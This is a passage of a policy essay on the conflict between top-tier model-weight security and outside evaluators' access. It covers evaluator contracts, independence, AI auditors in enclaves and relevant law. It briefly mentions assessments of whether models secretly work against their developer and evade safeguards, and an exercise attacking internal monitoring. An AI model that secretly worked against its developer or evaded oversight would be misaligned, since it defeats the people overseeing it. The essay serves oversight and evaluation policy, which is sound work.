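*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* uses sets to define the conflict between developer and evaluator. Let P(D) be everything the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R(E) everything the evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if these sets overlap, meaning P(D) ∩ R(E) is not empty. Likewise, P(E) is everything the evaluator wants to keep from the developer, and R(D) everything the developer needs from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if P(E) and R(D) also overlap.

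Developers want to hide some information that evaluators need in order to interpret their results, such as what the training data contains. Researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, but the drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones.

The paper finds that existing proposals rarely consider what evaluators might have to keep secret. An evaluator may want to hide both her test questions and how she scores the answers, since a developer could train a model to suit either. Some tests also contain dangerous information about weapons or hacking.

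SL5 makes the conflict worse, because a company following the draft has security reasons to see nearly everything the evaluator does. Its staff may read her prompts, they test and sign her code, and her escort logs her activities. The log that would expose a spy also shows the company how she looks for misbehaviour. The company could partly remedy this by forbidding the staff who review her work from discussing it with anyone who trains models, an arrangement much like the clean teams in *Frontier AI Auditing*. She would still have to trust the company to enforce this rule.

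### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge of access. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for such work also included time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

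Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the highest also get access comparable to an employee's. METR was the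 only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in the lowest by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
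| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people for four months | Whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview and may withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
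| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Most of this access is much more limited than free work with the weights. METR's team at OpenAI, for example, can sample answers from saved versions of a model, which is a form of query access. Anthropic's ban on architectural details would make much white-box research difficult, because a researcher who records activations soon learns how many layers a model has and how wide they are. Goodfire's access comes closest to AL3, which is notable because Charnock and colleagues found no outside white-box pilots on closed models as of January 2026. But Goodfire's work is also the hardest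 to distinguish from a contractor's.

Anthropic and OpenAI set different terms for what outside evaluators can publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could therefore keep an awkward remark out of the report by refusing to confirm it, though Apollo could disclose the refusal.

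Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that they work on short pilots, can't read the company's internal messages and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the team. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors themselves have disclosed most of the terms the article criticizes.

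Evaluators who rely on interviews also need employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, such fear would make interviews less useful.

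None of these arrangements tests whether embedded evaluators can work at SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* notes that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach that level. METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware and desks in the company's offices. Under the draft standard, every machine connected to the protected network would have to stay inside a Red Zone, so the staff would have to be there whenever they used one.

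### Who chooses, who pays and who can end the work

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Unlike a bank, an AI company can choose and dismiss its evaluators unless a law forbids it. An evaluator who expects to lose access over a harsh report may soften it without being asked.

METR's record suggests that this need not happen. In a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, it found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Two months earlier, METR had published the results of an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still gave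 METR deeper access in October. That is encouraging, but it is one evaluator's experience with one company, and METR is well known enough that excluding it would attract attention.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. The independence of the consulting firm Accenture from Anthropic is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a business relationship to protect. A group of evaluators has published an open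 letter against such ties.

Outside funding would help, for instance from a foundation or from a pool that all developers pay into and someone else distributes. But it wouldn't stop a company from rejecting a critic and calling the rejection a security decision. To prevent this, a government agency could vet researchers and keep a list of people whom companies must accept as safe to admit. The agency would also have access to records that private vetters lack, and Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need this help.

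Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer has a partial precedent. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, selected Scale AI, a private firm, to develop tests with it and run them (Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*). Developers could still choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the institute. Scale also sells training data to AI companies, so government selection did not remove the commercial ties. A government that controls the list of approved evaluators could also abuse it by leaving off foreigners or its own critics. It would be safer for the government to decide only whether someone is a security risk, and for a separate body to choose among the people cleared.

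Any company at SL5 will insist on being able to remove an outside researcher immediately if it suspects her of spying. This is reasonable, but if vetting a replacement takes months, the company can also stall an inconvenient audit by removing one person. The evaluation organisation could protect itself by having spare staff cleared in advance and by announcing publicly when someone is excluded.

### Automated auditors

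An AI auditor might avoid some of these problems. It would run in a hardware enclave beside the company's confidential files, using code that both sides had approved, and only its report would leave. This would remove the need for a background check on the auditor and the risk that the auditor later joins a rival. If the enclave worked as intended, neither side would see the other's secrets, which would reduce the mutual privacy problem for both.

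Present AI agents aren't reliable enough to do this alone. The agent in *AuditBench* often failed to find the hidden behaviour, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack had similar problems when they used agents on real evidence. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." People outside an enclave would find such errors harder to catch because they would see the report but not the evidence.

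The two sides would also have to agree on which model to use. The host company's own model might share the flaws the auditor is looking for, and a rival is unlikely to send its best weights to a competitor's building. An open-weight model avoids both problems but is less capable. Whichever model they chose, the company could plant text in its files to mislead the auditor, and it would control the building that houses the enclave. For now, an AI auditor would be more useful as an assistant that searches millions of pages and points a vetted human evaluator to the few hundred she should read.

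## When the conflict would arise and what current rules demand

No company protects a model at SL5 today, so none has yet had to choose between SL5 and giving outside researchers access. A company will face that choice when it decides that a model needs SL5. Companies mostly set the capability thresholds for that decision themselves, and the law so far imposes few precise duties on them to protect their weights or to give anyone else access to them.

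### What developers promise now

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. There was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA leak presumably doesn't count, because Meta itself had sent those weights to researchers.

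In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Her estimate was informal, and companies have tightened their security since, so it is a poor guide to their current levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links specific capabilities to security levels. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The plans refer to ASL-3, Anthropic's package of security measures and safeguards against misuse.

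| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
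| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, and risk reports with outside review | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls that hold even against malicious employees with the most access |

Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company previously committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them. The main exception applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the third threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.

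These recommendations go no higher than SL4, but for automated research Anthropic wants to stop even attackers backed by top-tier states from causing catastrophe with stolen weights. On RAND's scale, SL4 is meant to stop most of those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. A company that took Anthropic's aim literally might need SL5. Anthropic allows for this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety agreement.

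Whether a security standard covers insiders matters as much as its level. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). A company that doesn't claim it can stop employees recruited by a state has a weak case for refusing an outside evaluator because a state might recruit her. The company could reply that it shouldn't enlarge a risk it can't yet control, but as the earlier example with 50 employees showed, ten outsiders add little to that risk when the employees are already exposed.

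So the full conflict would arise with later models, but a version of it could begin at SL4, one level below SL5. RAND's policy against third-party access to the weights starts at SL4, which is also the level Anthropic recommends for automated research. If companies move to SL4 and adopt that policy as written, outside researchers could lose access to the weights before anyone builds an SL5 facility.

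### A threshold in 2027, facilities in 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force's timetable calls for SL5 to be available as an option by 2028 or 2029, with six months to activate it. The timetable is aimed mainly at companies close to automating their own research. Thiergart and colleagues apply SL5 protection to "covered models", which each company designates using its own capability thresholds. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing, but this does not commit either company to anything.

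Models that need the highest security may arrive before the facilities built to protect them. In its public safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its policy has two tests for AI research. The first is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

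If a model passed either test in March 2027 and the first SL5 facility opened in December 2028, the company would have to protect the model at a lower level for 21 months. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies may not close this gap themselves, because they would bear only part of the harm if a foreign state stole or corrupted their models, and because a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't risks falling behind them. He therefore wants the American government to pay for much of the preparation, including full-scale facilities that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

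Anthropic has begun to test what such security would involve. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale simulation of isolated networks, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to focus on more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

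By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had not concentrated on physical security to match, so the prototypes are some way short of SL5. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon and had started introducing controls from an inventory it had drawn up. Work like this should help answer Thiergart's 2025 question of whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. If Anthropic publishes the results, they should also give a better estimate of how slowly an experiment runs under strict rules than my invented examples do.

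During the gap, outside access would be easier to justify on security grounds than it will be later, and outsiders could examine a model when its abilities first became alarming. But a state would also most want to steal that model during those months. A security team that knows it is behind may cut access wherever it can, starting with people who don't work for the company.

### The best-protected models may be the least examined

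Thousands of customers use a public model in ways its developer never tried, and outside researchers can at least query it without asking permission. A developer that runs a model only inside an SL5 network loses both kinds of scrutiny, as well as the revenue from selling it.

Some strong models already have no outside users. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system it called Model 2, and told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. It led by only about a month of progress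 on the company's broader capability index, so its strengths may be specialized. Even so, Model 2 is the sort of model an SL5 network would be built for.

Anthropic published a risk report that covered Model 2. Its policy requires it to analyse an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, at least where the risks concern misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must seek outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the automated AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, can also ask for a review, but thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

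Outside reviews can fall behind the models too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, because the report it reviewed made no claims about Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already given selected partners access to that model by the time METR published.

When Anthropic calls in reviewers, it gives them the report with almost no redactions. Its policy allows it to withhold information for legal reasons, but not merely because the information is sensitive or might leak. Reviewers can publish their criticism, though not confidential details such as the model's architecture or size. This review requires no access to the weights, but under SL5 it would still create a conflict, because the company would be sending people outside its protected network the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want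 it to guard.

The METR team that joined Anthropic in October may fill part of the gap, since its access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk staff. An internal model can therefore still get outside scrutiny, but only if the company grants access, while a public model gets some regardless.

A second Anthropic project could make any remaining scrutiny more reliable. The company built a prototype to detect tampering by attackers, which checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. An evaluator could also use it to confirm that the model she tested is the one the company uses for its research, which attestation alone can't show. But she would need a way to verify the check without relying entirely on Anthropic, and the prototype wasn't designed to provide one.

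### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest relevant law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't name a security level. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

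The Act does not specifically require a company to hand over its weights, but its wording could support deeper access than queries. A company might meet a request by running the Commission's analyses itself or by hosting the Commission's experts on site. At an American SL5 facility, those experts would be foreign nationals, which would complicate vetting. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it is also uncertain how far it applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research in the United States.

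The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Each signatory sets a security goal that covers non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do. The goal therefore includes defence against a top-tier state only if the company expects such a state to attack.

The code also asks for evaluation by qualified outsiders in many cases. Evaluators should get access suited to the test, which can include activations, gradients and model versions with few safeguards. When deciding what access to give, the company has to consider the risk to the model's security and take precautions. This requirement is a reason to control access carefully, but a company could also cite it to justify offering less.

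Two exceptions could matter more. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. To qualify, evaluators must have adequate information security. If only a few dozen people in the world could satisfy an SL5 company's security staff, the second exception might unintentionally become the norm.

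In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures can do much of the work with documents, logs and interviews. So a duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor the right to open a model, and a rule would need more specific wording to provide for an AL3 examination.

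The US standards agency NIST is developing security guidance for AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, compares these centres with scientific supercomputers and sets out the main threats, including model theft. It covers the computing environment, leaving buildings, suppliers and staff to other work, and mentions that some high-security centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. NIST collected comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary for companies, so it creates no duty to protect weights and no right to examine them.

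| Rule | Force | Protection it asks for | Access for outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Binding | An adequate level of cybersecurity | The Commission or its appointed experts can request technical access to the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Defence against non-state attackers, insiders and other expected attackers | Access suited to each evaluation, sometimes to internals |
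| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Depends on what the audit has to check | An audit, which need not involve the weights |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | An external auditor |
| NIST's draft guidance | Voluntary for companies | Basic recommendations against the main threats | No right of access |
| Anthropic's policy | The company's own promise | At least ASL-3 | Reviewers read the risk report in certain cases |

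None of these rules gives an independent academic a right to work freely with a company's weights, and none requires SL5. A company could satisfy most of them with documents, queries and perhaps approved analyses. The law therefore doesn't yet force companies to choose between the highest security level and outside access. It also gives researchers little to rely on if a company denies them access for the sake of security.

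### Finishing the research before the model moves

A company could let outsiders examine a model under ordinary security and then transfer it to SL5. Six months between the decision and activation would be enough for a fairly serious study. Apollo's embedded assessment at OpenAI, for example, was planned to last four months. Researchers could use interactive tools, follow up surprising results, and leave before the strictest rules took effect.

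This would work best for a finished model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that could house such models in an emergency. Tests by outside researchers might reveal that a model needs to be moved there. But the pilots would support inference but not initial training, so the new facility might be unable to run the deeper tests those researchers wanted to do next.

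Timing is a more serious problem for security. A thief who copies the weights in March still has them when the company activates SL5 in September. If the company gives researchers broad access in the last months before the move, it creates an obvious target after announcing, at least internally, that the model needs the best protection available. Letting the researchers work on site could reduce the danger, though the building and the staff vetting would still fall short of SL5.

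Early access also can't cover what happens later. The company may fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools, or give it more responsibility for research. Someone may develop a better test for hidden motives a year after the outsiders have left. And once SL5 facilities exist, a company may train its next model inside one from the start, as envisaged in the draft standard. That model would never be under looser rules, so early access would work for one generation of models at most.

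### Designing room for evaluators now

Companies could include outside evaluation in their plans for SL5 facilities while there is still time to change the buildings and chips. Otherwise, a company may want to admit evaluators in 2029 but have no place for them to work.

Nevo's plan for government-owned centres could easily exclude outside evaluators, because it would limit physical access to vetted people who are necessary for the facility's operation. Evaluators aren't needed to run a data centre, so they would qualify only if the planners made independent testing one of the centre's purposes. Nevo also suggests running the centres through partnerships like those behind the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. That could help outside evaluators, since many of those laboratories already host visiting scientists.

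Anthropic could start more cheaply with its prototypes. Alongside its own workloads, it could run a few typical evaluation jobs on them: a fine-tuning test, a set of activation measurements, and an investigation that needs 40 successive steps. This would show which jobs are practical in an isolated environment before the company ordered any hardware. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including evaluators' funding and independence. Facility requirements would fit in that proposal, and regulators could later ask other companies to meet them.

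Letting evaluators work in a well-tested area of an air-gapped facility could also improve safety, because they wouldn't have to build their own evaluation environments. Anthropic traced the three break-ins it disclosed in July to a mistake inside a third party's evaluation environment.

The chips for a facility that opens in 2029 may have to support methods that researchers invent after the design is final, but each extra function gives attackers something else to exploit. A reasonable compromise might be to build in the few operations that many methods share, such as recording and changing activations, then allow new combinations of them after review. Even this would need careful testing because of the composition attacks that worry Thiergart and colleagues.

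A company that builds a room for evaluators also doesn't have to let anyone use it. Of the two approaches, I would still put most of the effort into early design, because a company can reverse a refusal in a few months, while adding a missing hardware feature would take longer. Evaluation before the move is worthwhile for models that companies train before SL5 facilities are ready, provided the researchers work under the best protection the company can manage at the time.
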